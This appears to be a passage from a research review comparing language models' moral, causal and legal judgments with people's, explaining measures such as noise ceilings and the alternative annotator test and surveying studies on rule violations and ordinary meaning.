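Here F(x) is the share of answers at or below x, for people (h) and the model (m), and we add up the differences over the points of the scale. W is the average distance we have to move answers along the scale to turn one set into the other. Suppose half of the people answer 2 and half answer 6, while the model always answers 4. The means are identical, but every answer has to move two points, so W is 2. On a yes/no question, W is the difference between the two proportions (0.18 and 0.23 for the chairman).

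*Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues) used this distance to find the temperature settings at which three models' ratings came closest to those of 320 people. Higher temperatures produced biases more like people's. Because the settings were chosen to fit these ratings, confirming the match would require new stories, as it would with a hand-picked persona.

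The Wasserstein distance between two finite samples is almost never zero, even if they come from the same population, so a useful reference point is the distance between two random halves of the human participants. If a model is no further from one half than the other half is, it matches people as closely as those data can show.

### The noise ceiling

Correlations need a similar reference point. The mean human judgment in each condition comes from a limited sample, so even a model that predicted the population means perfectly would differ from the observed ones. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation we can expect from such a model.

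To estimate it, we split the participants at random into two halves, calculate the condition means in each half and correlate them. We repeat this for many splits and average the results to get the *split-half reliability*, r. Each half contains only half the participants, so its means are noisier than those of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

R is the correlation we would expect between the full sample's means and those of a second, equally large sample. Both samples contain noise, but a perfect model's predictions would not, so the model's correlation with the full sample's means can exceed R, up to a ceiling of √R. If the halves have a correlation of 0.6, R is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87.

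Researchers often forget to take the square root of R. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) describe this mistake in neuroscience, where models predict brain recordings. R limits the share of *variance* that a model can explain, but people treat it as the highest possible correlation. In the example, a model with a correlation of 0.80 reaches 92% of the true ceiling. Dividing by R instead of its square root would give 107%, wrongly placing the model above the ceiling. Maier and colleagues also show that common methods of estimating the ceiling for brain recordings set it too low in some settings, so a model "at the ceiling" may still have room to improve.

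A model can even agree with half of the participants better than the other half does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), differences by ideology across survey questions had a correlation of only 0.35 between the two halves of the participants, but 0.47 between a fine-tuned model and a half. This doesn't make the model superhuman, because a noise-free prediction could have reached about √0.35 = 0.59.

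A model's means are noisy too if they come from only a few runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for both sources of noise with an approximate ceiling of √(Rₕ × Rₘ), where Rₕ and Rₘ are the reliabilities of the human and model answers. If these are 0.75 and 0.80, the ceiling is 0.77, compared with 0.87 when only human noise is counted. More model runs would bring it back toward 0.87, which is easier than recruiting more people to raise the human reliability.

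Noise also limits how low the mean absolute error can go. With Nie and colleagues' 25 answers per story, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.08 on stories that split the population evenly.

### Few conditions, wide intervals

A noise ceiling accounts for the small number of people in each condition. The small number of conditions is a separate problem. It explains the wide 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's correlation of 0.58 on valid consent. To calculate such an interval, we convert r to a quantity whose uncertainty is easier to describe:

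z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(K − 3)

For r = 0.58, z is 0.66. With nine conditions, the standard error is 1 / √6 = 0.41, so the interval for z runs from −0.14 to 1.46. Converting the ends back to correlations gives −0.14 to 0.90, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight negative relation to a very close match. With 36 conditions, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.31 to 0.76.

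K is the number of conditions, so a thousand more runs of GPT-4 on the same nine would hardly narrow the interval. The interval is already wide, but it may still be too narrow because the formula treats the conditions as independent. The nine consent conditions are three versions each of a medical, a sexual and a police story, and a model that gets one version of a story wrong may get the other two wrong for the same reason.

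### Comparing the model with one more person

None of these measures settles how good a score has to be. A correlation of 0.6 might be poor for a model and still better than most individual people would manage. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual members of the human group. Their test, which they developed for people who label data, works as follows:

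1. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the model or this person comes closer to the answers of everyone else.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well. This is the model's *advantage probability* over that person. Calculate the person's advantage over the model in the same way.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher, after subtracting an allowance of 10 to 20 percentage points from the person's share because models are cheaper than people.
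4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running many tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. The test adds a human standard for a good score and a clear decision about whether a model could replace a person.

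However, it doesn't reward spread in a model's answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring model always gives the majority's answer or, for numerical ratings, the mean. In the chairman story, a model that always calls the harm intentional and the help unintentional agrees with a randomly chosen person 79.5% of the time, averaged over the two versions. Two randomly chosen people in Knobe's experiment would agree about 67.5% of the time. By this standard, the unanimous models do better than another person because they leave out the minority's answers.

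The test can also favour a model like Model C. On a dataset of summary ratings, Mistral's correlation with people was only 0.12, against 0.54 for GPT-4o, yet its average advantage probability was higher (0.62 against 0.48). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. When most people give the same rating, a model's ratings can be close to theirs even if it doesn't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

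The test also requires the same people to judge many of the items, which doesn't happen in a between-subjects experiment. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's answer, and checks whether agreement within the trio falls. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

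One of the datasets, Scruples, contains moral judgments about everyday anecdotes. Agreement among people was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person in each trio and fell to 0.08 when a small Llama model did. For studies in which disagreement itself matters, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a model if it makes the answers too uniform. On Scruples, the permitted change would be about 0.06 in either direction, so Gemini's increase of 0.07 might well count against it.

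The newer test usually needs about 100 items, and the consent experiment had only nine conditions. Nie and colleagues' 206 stories, with 25 answers each, would be enough. But Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, and people were close to evenly split on more than a third of those stories.

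## Do models attribute causes as people do?

People's judgments about what caused an outcome depend partly on who broke a rule. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) studied this in *Normality and actual causal strength* with a story about a motion detector that goes off whenever more than one person appears in a room. A boss tells Suzy to be in the room at exactly 9 am and tells Billy to stay away that morning. Both arrive at 9 am, and the detector goes off. People agree more strongly that Billy caused this when he was told to stay away than when he had permission to come, even though his arrival makes the same physical difference in both cases.

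The effect reverses if one person is enough to set off the detector. When Billy and Suzy again arrive together, people agree less that Billy caused the alarm if he broke a rule by coming than if he didn't. Psychologists call a causal structure *conjunctive* when the outcome needs both acts and *disjunctive* when either act is enough.

### Why breaking a rule can make someone less of a cause

Psychologists already knew about the conjunctive effect and had several explanations for it. For example, people might call Billy the cause because they want to blame him, or because they think the question is about responsibility. But a wish to blame Billy should raise his rating with either detector. Icard and colleagues derived the disjunctive effect from a theory of how people judge causes, and two experiments confirmed it. As far as they knew, nobody had considered the effect before.

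According to the theory, people judge a cause by imagining how things might have gone. Sometimes they imagine that Billy stays away and check whether the detector stays silent, which tests whether his arrival was *necessary*. Sometimes they imagine that he comes and check whether the detector would still go off if other circumstances were different, which tests whether his arrival was *sufficient*. People imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. If Billy breaks a rule by coming, they more readily imagine him staying away, so they give necessity more weight.

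Let P(C) be the tendency to imagine Billy arriving and P(A) the tendency to imagine Suzy arriving. The strength of Billy's arrival as a cause is then:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

With the two-person detector, necessity is 1, because the detector stays silent without Billy. Sufficiency is P(A), because his arrival sets it off only if Suzy comes too. With the one-person detector, necessity is 0, because Suzy would have set it off anyway, and sufficiency is 1. This gives:

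- both needed: strength = (1 − P(C)) + P(C) × P(A)
- either enough: strength = P(C)

Suppose P(A) is 0.9 and the boss's ban lowers P(C) from 0.9 to 0.1:

| | Billy has permission | Billy breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Either enough | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The numbers are illustrative, since Icard and colleagues assume only that P(C) is higher for more normal events. For any P(A) below 1, lowering P(C) raises Billy's strength in the conjunctive case and lowers it in the disjunctive one.

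Swapping the two roles in the formula gives Suzy's causal strength. Billy's ban lowers it from 0.91 to 0.19 when the detector needs both people, but it stays at 0.9 when either is enough. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in people's ratings of Suzy, and Icard and colleagues designed their measure to fit it. The disjunctive effect on Billy is better evidence for the theory because it was a new prediction. But that effect doesn't establish that people actually imagine alternatives in this way, which Icard and colleagues say they did not test directly.

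The one-person detector is the more informative test of a language model. A model that gives a higher causal rating to anyone who breaks a rule would match people's judgments about the two-person detector but not the one-person detector.

### The best correlation and the wrong direction

Almeida and colleagues reran the experiment with four stories: the motion detector and others about a bridge, a computer and a battery. With two causal structures and a version with and without a rule violation, this made the 16 conditions mentioned earlier. When both acts were needed, all four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, as people do, although the interval for Claude 2.1 included zero. They disagreed about the cases in which either act was enough:

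| Model | Correlation with people over 16 conditions (95% interval) | Effect of breaking a rule when either act was enough, as Cohen's d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 (0.28 to 0.88) | +1.20 (0.58 to 1.82) |
| Llama 2 | 0.40 (−0.12 to 0.75) | −0.33 (−0.91 to 0.26) |
| Gemini Pro | 0.24 (−0.29 to 0.65) | +0.71 (0.08 to 1.35) |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.01 (−0.50 to 0.49) | −0.48 (−1.44 to 0.19) |

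GPT-4's ratings correlated most strongly with people's, and only its correlation was statistically significant. But it rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause even when either act alone was enough to produce the outcome, which is the opposite of what people do. Claude 2.1's ratings had no correlation with people's, but they moved in the same direction.

GPT-4 gave a rating of 4 in every run when nobody broke a rule. This lack of variation inflates Cohen's d, so the size of GPT-4's effect is uncertain. The direction is much more certain, because the whole interval lies above zero.

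An invented example shows how a model can correlate well with people and still get this effect backwards. Suppose people and a model give these average ratings:

| | Both needed, permission | Both needed, rule broken | Either enough, permission | Either enough, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Model | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.74, even though breaking a rule lowers people's ratings in the last two columns and raises the model's. The correlation is still this high because both give by far their highest rating to the rule-breaker whose act was needed for the outcome, which outweighs the smaller disagreement.

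Claude 2.1's result could also come from differences between the four stories, since these affect a correlation over 16 conditions. If a model gives higher ratings to the bridge story than to the battery story, and people do the reverse, the model's correlation falls even if it responds to broken rules as people do.

The data don't establish that Claude 2.1 was the better match. Its interval runs from −1.44 to 0.19, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small one in the wrong direction. Dividing 100 runs among the two structures and the two versions leaves about 25 for each combination, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Llama 2's interval includes zero too.

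Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and GPT-4 all showed a significant interaction between breaking a rule and the causal structure, so testing for the interaction doesn't distinguish them either. GPT-4's interaction was significant because its increase was larger when both acts were needed. A researcher relying on the correlation would choose GPT-4, one looking at the direction of the effect would choose Claude 2.1 or Llama 2, and one checking only for a significant interaction would accept all three. The average ratings for each combination, with their intervals, would have shown the disagreement directly.

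Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro may moralize causation more than people do, may be less sensitive to causal structure, or may reason about the two structures differently. GPT-4 can't have ignored the structure completely, since its increase was larger in the conjunctive cases. Its answers in fact fit an older measure of causal strength, which Icard and colleagues discuss and reject as an account of people's judgments. This measure is the amount by which a cause raises the probability of its effect:

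strength = P(E | C) − P(E)

With the same numbers as before, breaking the rule raises Billy's strength from 0.09 to 0.81 when both people are needed and from 0.01 to 0.09 when either is enough. GPT-4's ratings also rise in both cases, and more in the conjunctive one. The match shows that a model can follow a consistent pattern that differs from people's, but not that GPT-4 calculates anything like this measure. A general tendency to fault rule-breakers could produce similar ratings.

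### A wider set of stories

*MoCa*, a 2023 study by Nie and colleagues, is much broader than a four-story experiment that tests one effect closely. It uses 144 causal stories from 20 papers and 62 moral stories from four papers. For the causal stories, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome. For the moral stories, it is whether an act is permissible, such as killing a teenager who is about to set off a bomb that would kill him and everyone else in the building.

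GPT-4 agreed with people more often than any other model did, on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones, with margins of error of about 6 and 9 percentage points. On the moral stories, always answering "ambiguous" would have agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did. On the causal stories, the best fixed answer was "no", which would have agreed with people 34.7% of the time.

The three labels were a harsh test for a chat model. Nie and colleagues first ran a few stories ten times each at a high temperature and got the same answer every time, so they collected only one answer per story. GPT-4 could therefore match the "ambiguous" label, used for stories that divided people, only by replying that it was not sure.

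The AUC measures how well a model separates the "yes" stories from the "no" stories, leaving out the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 scored 0.61 on causation and 0.74 on morality, where 0.5 is chance. By this measure, it did clearly better on the moral stories, a difference that doesn't show in the two agreement rates.

The labels are also noisy because each story has only 25 answers. If the population is split exactly evenly on a story, there is about an 11.5% chance of getting the 16 or more yeses that make it a "yes", and the same chance of getting the nine or fewer that make it a "no". About 23% of evenly split stories would therefore get a clear label by chance. Conversely, if 70% of the population would say yes, the story still has about a 19% chance of being labeled ambiguous.

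This noise would lower the score of even a model that knew the population's exact views, but it is very unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's disagreement. Such a model would have an expected score as low as 43% only if nearly every story lay just beyond one of the cut-offs, where the label is close to a coin toss.

An agreement rate can improve for the wrong reason. In a further experiment, Nie and colleagues used an automatic search to find prompts that brought models closer to people. For text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the best prompt for the moral stories was "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges acts by their results. It raised agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%, but the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.46, so the model became worse than chance at telling permissible acts from impermissible ones. The prompt probably moved the model's probabilities towards the middle, which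 raises agreement when "ambiguous" is the most common label.

The higher agreement also doesn't mean that people are consequentialists. In one story, killing five children in an orphanage would save hundreds of others, but people overwhelmingly refused to allow it.

### Which features shifted the answers

Two experts had marked the features of each story, which let Nie and colleagues estimate factor weights. The causal stories varied in six features: the causal structure, whether an event was normal, whether the norm was a rule or a habit, whether the agent knew what they were doing, whether they acted or failed to act, and the timing of events. The moral stories varied in five. Some of the clearest comparisons are:

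| Feature of the story | Effect on people's answers | Effect on models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| An event was abnormal | More often a cause | Stronger than in people for text-davinci-003; absent in three smaller models |
| The norm was a rule rather than a habit | More often a cause | Similar for GPT-4 and Claude v1; reversed for ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 |
| The agent also benefited | More permissible | Similar for Claude v1; reversed for GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 |
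| The agent used personal force, such as pushing someone | Less permissible | Similar only for GPT-4 and ChatGPT |
| The harm was a side effect rather than a means | More permissible | No clear effect in any model |

GPT-4 gave the type of norm and personal force about as much weight as people did, but it differed from people in how it weighted who benefited and whether the harm was a side effect. The difference on side effects is striking because philosophers have long debated the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, so it presumably appeared often in the training data.

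Developers trained ChatGPT and Claude v1 with similar methods, using people's ratings of the models' replies, but the type of norm and who benefited each affected the two models' judgments differently. Nie and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may itself make models' judgments about self-interest differ from people's. People often favour themselves when they have to choose but prefer others to be altruistic, and raters judge the model's replies rather than make their own choices. This explanation is plausible for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but it doesn't account for Claude v1's results.

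The models might also have differed from people because they misread the stories. For each of four models, Nie and colleagues took ten causal and ten moral stories on which the model had disagreed with people, and asked it to explain its answers. The small text-curie-001 misstated the facts in eight of its ten causal stories, while GPT-4 did so in none of its 20 stories. The sample is small, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4's disagreements came mostly from how it weighed the facts.

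A separate test gave an older model, text-davinci-002, extracts from the stories and a few examples. The model identified the type of norm correctly 97.3% of the time, but it identified the causal structure, meaning how two causes combined, only 74.7% of the time. Always choosing the more common structure would have scored 67.3%. The motion-detector experiment depends on recognizing both the norm and the causal structure.

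### Do the failures persist in later models?

The best direct evidence about later models concerns *actual causation*, which is whether one particular event caused another. An example is whether David's smoking caused his cancer, as opposed to whether smoking causes cancer in general. Formal theories usually start from the "but-for" test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. They then refine the test for difficult cases, such as those where a backup cause would have produced the outcome anyway.

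Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested six models on 187 existing stories with yes/no labels based on the majority of people's answers. The stories come from a project to which Nie and colleagues had submitted an earlier version of their own dataset, so the two sets probably overlap. All six models matched the majority more often on the 46 questions about intention than on the 141 about causation. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, which matched the majority on 85.2% of the intention questions and 54.9% of the causation questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on causation, with 67.2%.

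People didn't match these labels very often either, scoring 69.6% on average, because a story on which people split 51 to 49 still gets a single "correct" answer.

Zhang and colleagues then built a larger test of 1,093 stories. Reasoning models did poorly on it. DeepSeek-R1 matched 57.1% of the labels and QwQ-32B 55.0%, while always answering "yes" would have matched 53.8%. Seven models that answered without a long chain of reasoning matched between 58.7% and 64.9%, and telling them to think step by step didn't consistently help.

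These scores are weaker evidence about people than the earlier scores. GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories by moving existing stories to new settings, and each rewritten story kept the label of its original. Keeping the label assumes that people would give the same verdict in the new setting. When four people answered a random sample of 100 stories from the full set, they matched only 65.75% of the labels on average.

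Models did better when Zhang and colleagues broke the task into steps. The model first lists the events, then judges whether each one was necessary or sufficient, broke a norm or was intentional. A fixed set of rules, based on research into people's judgments, turns these answers into a verdict. With this method, GPT-4's score rose from 63.8% to 71.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 57.1% to 69.7%. Some of the gain may come from how the test was made, because Zhang and colleagues had used the same rules to check the labels of the rewritten stories, and every story passed. A model that identifies the features correctly and follows the rules will therefore agree with those labels.

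The rules also seem to conflict with people's judgments about the one-person motion detector. When two simultaneous acts were each sufficient, the rules select the one with greater responsibility, judged by broken norms and intentions. If breaking a norm increases responsibility, the rules count Billy, who was banned from acting, as the cause and Suzy as not a cause. In the human experiments, the ban made people less inclined to call Billy a cause and didn't change their view of Suzy. A method can therefore predict majority verdicts better across many stories and still get this effect wrong. Yes/no labels make such an error hard to notice, because the label stays "yes" even if the share of people saying "yes" falls from 80% to 60%.

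In the later results, the reasoning models of 2025 still disagreed with people about causes. The results don't show whether these models also made GPT-4's specific mistake, because Zhang and colleagues report overall accuracy rather than the effect of a broken rule in each causal structure.

Research on a related task gives some reason to expect improvement. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, asked people and four models to judge probabilities when two causes could produce the same effect. GPT-4o and Claude, but not Gemini Pro or GPT-3.5, showed "explaining away", which means judging one cause less likely when the effect has occurred and the other cause is known to be present. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), both people and models judged an effect more probable when more of its causes were present. Step-by-step reasoning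 brought the less human-like models closer to people, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85.

Models that do well on these tasks can track how several causes combine, so any mistakes they make about Billy are less likely to come from a complete inability to follow causal structure. But the tasks test judgments about how likely something is. In the motion-detector story, the model is given all the facts and has to judge how much one person's act counts as a cause. A model can predict the alarm perfectly and still put too much weight on the broken rule.

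## Do models judge rule violations as people do?

In the motion-detector story, the boss tells Billy to stay away, so Billy clearly breaks a rule by coming. In real disputes, people often disagree about whether someone broke a rule. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) describes a rule that forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A guest who walks in barefoot with very dirty feet obeys the rule's *text* but defeats its *purpose*. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the text but still keeps the floor clean.

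Whether either guest broke the rule is a separate question from whether breaking it was acceptable. If someone collapses in the apartment, a paramedic who runs in wearing boots breaks the rule, but hardly anyone would object. People can also disagree about what the rule's words ordinarily mean, such as whether slippers count as shoes. A model could match people on one of these questions but not the others, and researchers have studied the questions in separate experiments.

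### Text, purpose and moral disapproval

Judges sometimes depart from the text of a law. In 2019, the Irish High Court ruled that Roderick Jones, an Australian, did not qualify for Irish citizenship. The law required a year's "continuous residence", and the court took this to exclude anyone who had spent even a day abroad. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading as too literal and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel.

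It is hard to tell whether such decisions follow what the lawmakers wanted or the judges' own sense of what is reasonable, because most rules have decent purposes and the two usually agree. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, separated the two by inventing rules with bad purposes.

In one story, a nuclear power plant admits only trained personnel to its control room. Some participants read that the rule exists to prevent accidents, and others read that it exists to hide inhumane research on radiation exposure. Suppose a human rights activist completes the training and enters the room. She obeys the rule's text but, in the second version, defeats its purpose. If people judge by what the rule-makers wanted, they should say she broke the rule, but if they judge by their own moral views, they should say she didn't.

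In the first of six experiments, 127 law students judged this rule and three others, about touching people outside the home, driving above 30 km/h and using firearms near wild boar. Each student read only about good purposes or only about bad ones. They judged four cases, one for each combination of violating or respecting the rule's text and its purpose, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person had violated the rule.

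The text had the most influence on these ratings. Violating a good purpose raised them by 2.02 points on average, while violating a bad purpose raised them by 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. Bad purposes may still have had some effect, since the data are compatible with one of up to about 0.8 points. But the difference between the two effects was significant, so the students didn't simply enforce whatever the rule-makers wanted.

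At the end, the students also rated whether each person had done "a bad thing". Once Flanagan and colleagues accounted for these ratings, whether the violated purpose was good or bad no longer made a detectable difference. This suggests that the effect arises because people are readier to say someone broke a rule when they morally disapprove of what the person did.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest, because Flanagan and colleagues measured disapproval instead of varying it. They also asked about it after the students had given their verdicts, so deciding that someone broke a rule may have made students more inclined to call the act bad.

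### What the models did

When Almeida and colleagues reran this experiment with four language models, each model's mean ratings correlated moderately to highly with the students'. GPT-4 had by far the highest correlation, at 0.92. All four gave more weight to good purposes than to bad ones.

The models' ratings also varied about as much as people's. Within a condition, the standard deviation averaged 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for people. In the chairman and deception experiments, by contrast, models gave far more uniform answers than people. However, 1.36 is an average over four models, and each model gave only about a dozen ratings per condition, so it is weak evidence of how much any one model's ratings vary.

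The moral quality of a rule's purpose affected GPT-4's ratings especially strongly when someone obeyed the rule's text but violated its purpose. The students' ratings showed no significant increase in this effect in such cases, and the correlation does not reflect this difference.

Almeida and colleagues also asked the models whether each person had done a bad thing. Only Gemini Pro reproduced the students' whole pattern of significant results. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, violating a good purpose still had a different effect from violating a bad one after the analysis controlled for disapproval. The model whose verdicts were closest to the students' therefore seems to have reached them differently. But the comparison depends on which effects were statistically significant, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

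Nunes and colleagues have since tested how a rule's text and purpose affect newer models' judgments. They wrote new stories to match published ones and analysed new answers from 115 people. In one published story, a man brings a naughty pet monkey into a restaurant that bans dogs, and in the new version a woman brings a squawking parrot. Text and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by all four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2).

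Violating a rule's text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories but only 2.78 in the new ones. Nunes and colleagues had not predicted this difference, yet all four models also showed a smaller effect in the new stories. Such a small change is hard to notice by reading the stories, so the models' agreement with people here is better evidence of a close match than another high correlation would be.

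In a second group of smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations with people were at least 0.78, with a median of 0.91. Nunes and colleagues calculated separate correlations for several versions of the instructions and for a reversed answer scale. The agreement on text and purpose therefore doesn't depend on one model or one way of asking.

The models matched the spread of people's answers less well. The researchers chose each model's temperature to bring its spread as close as possible to people's, but in the first group of models the standard deviations still averaged between 0.57 and 0.70, against 1.16 for people. All the rules in these stories had ordinary purposes, such as preventing noisy pets from disturbing diners, so the experiments don't show whether newer models discount a bad purpose as the law students did.

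### Judging in a hurry

The time people have to decide also affects how they apply rules. In a later experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, participants who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, while those who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to its text. Nunes and colleagues added reminders of these time limits to the models' prompts.

The reminders did not change the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. When told to reflect, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus, like people, were more likely to judge that an act broke a rule if it violated only the rule's text. But when told to hurry, Claude 3 Opus gave less weight to the rule's purpose, whereas people gave it more. The newer Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the human pattern for both text and purpose.

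Nunes and colleagues argue that a model may be right to ignore the reminder. People answer differently in a hurry because they have less time to think, but telling a model it has four seconds doesn't reduce the computation behind its answer. This is a reasonable view of what it takes to apply a rule competently. But predicting how a police officer will apply a rule on the spot requires a model that responds to time pressure as people do, and GPT-4o would have failed at that.

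Some newer models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, which is closer to giving a person more time. More reasoning made no detectable difference to how most of these models applied rules. It led two of them, GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5, to rely more on a rule's purpose, whereas more time leads people to rely more on its text.

### When is it acceptable to break a rule?

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, asked about permission instead of violation. Their test, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short stories about three rules, with answers from US residents:

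| Rule | An exception few people accepted | An exception most people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Don't cut in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours (5% said it was OK) | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar (88%) |
| Don't interfere with other people's property | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all his neighbour's windows (3%) | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless he paints over a mural by the neighbour's daughter (87%) |
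| Don't cannonball into the camp pool | The rule protects children's art from splashes, and a small child makes a big splash (32%) | The rule prevents noise, and a bee is attacking the child (70%) |

Jin and colleagues invented the pool rule for the test, so people could not rely on familiar exceptions and had to consider the rule's purpose and what else was at stake. The child who jumps in to escape the bee may well violate both the rule's text and its purpose, but most people still think her jump is acceptable.

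The models of 2022 were poor at this. Jin and colleagues labelled each story with the majority's answer. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, matched 64% of the labels, while always forbidding the exception would have matched 61%. In almost all of its errors (98.5%), InstructGPT forbade something that most people allowed. For example, it would forbid a cannonball for the sake of the art class even on a day when there was no art class. When the researchers asked it to explain its answers, 79% of its explanations quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the case.

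Jin and colleagues then had the model answer a series of questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. With this method, called MoralCoT, refusals to allow an exception fell to 67% of the model's errors. Its F1 score, which drops when a model neglects either label, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100, but its accuracy barely changed (66%).

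The method did not bring the model's probabilities closer to the share of people who accepted each exception. The mean absolute error was 0.38 with and without it, while the baseline that always forbade the exception had a lower error of 0.26. The extra questions did make the model more likely to allow exceptions.

InstructGPT's literal reading of rules does not seem typical of later models, since a rule's purpose affected the judgments of all the models that Nunes and colleagues tested. But that result concerns whether someone broke a rule. A model can correctly judge that the diabetic customer jumped the queue and still differ from people on whether she was allowed to.

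### What do the words ordinarily mean?

Judges in the United States often interpret a law or contract by its *ordinary meaning*, how a typical speaker of the language would understand it. They have traditionally relied on their own intuitions and on dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or large collections of text. Some now ask a chatbot. In a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means.

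Newsom reasoned that these models are trained on everything from novels to gossip and comment threads, so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use words. In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", he described them more cautiously as an aid to use alongside dictionaries. Arbel and a fellow law professor, David Hoffman, defend the practice by arguing that a model only needs to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfect.

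Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had also judged, with about 30 answers per dispute. Each item consists of a policy's wording, a description of a loss, and the question of whether the policyholder is covered. The models were given this question in nine wordings. For example, one asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the options to "no or yes", and a third asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered.

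Many of the models' answers hardly depended on the facts. With the simplest wording, six models gave the same answer to at least 92% of the disputes, and three gave the same answer to all 138. GPT-4 did best. Its probabilities correlated at about 0.77 with the share of people who said the loss was covered, and they predicted the majority's answer in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to set how high GPT-4's probability had to be to count as a "yes".

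Some disagreements were large. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water" from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The obvious difficulty is that paint isn't water, but the prompt told the model to consider how people understand "internal source", which may partly explain the gap.

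Results were even less consistent across the nine wordings. GPT-4 reached the same verdict under all nine in only five of the 138 disputes. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could keep rewording the question until the model gave the desired answer.

This result is less bad than it looks, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes, and some of the other wordings would confuse people too. The human participants answered only a direct question about coverage, so we don't know how consistent they would have been across the nine wordings. Even so, changes such as reversing "yes or no" or swapping the order of two options affected the models' answers, though they should not change what a contract means.

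### The dispute over model-assisted interpretation

In a 2025 paper that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, Eric Martínez interpreted similar numbers more favourably, concluding that models can track what laypeople think at least as well as courts do. He compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on questions of ordinary meaning from real US cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view.

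Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results are broadly compatible with Martínez's. They object that a judge shouldn't rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Martínez has the better standard of comparison, because a judge who doesn't ask a model will also make mistakes about what ordinary people think. But his result isn't an argument for consulting a model unless the model corrects the judge's mistakes more often than it introduces new ones. Comparing how often judges and models each agree with laypeople can't show whether it does. We would have to know how well judges do with a model's help.

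The age and type of the models also limit what the insurance experiment can show. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models that, apart from GPT-4, had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Newsom appeals to the amount of text that models learn from. Their results are good evidence that learning from a lot of text is not enough to match people's judgments, but weaker evidence about current systems. In a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly consistent across wordings, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Consistency makes it harder for a lawyer to manipulate a model by rephrasing the question, but the model can still be wrong about what people think.

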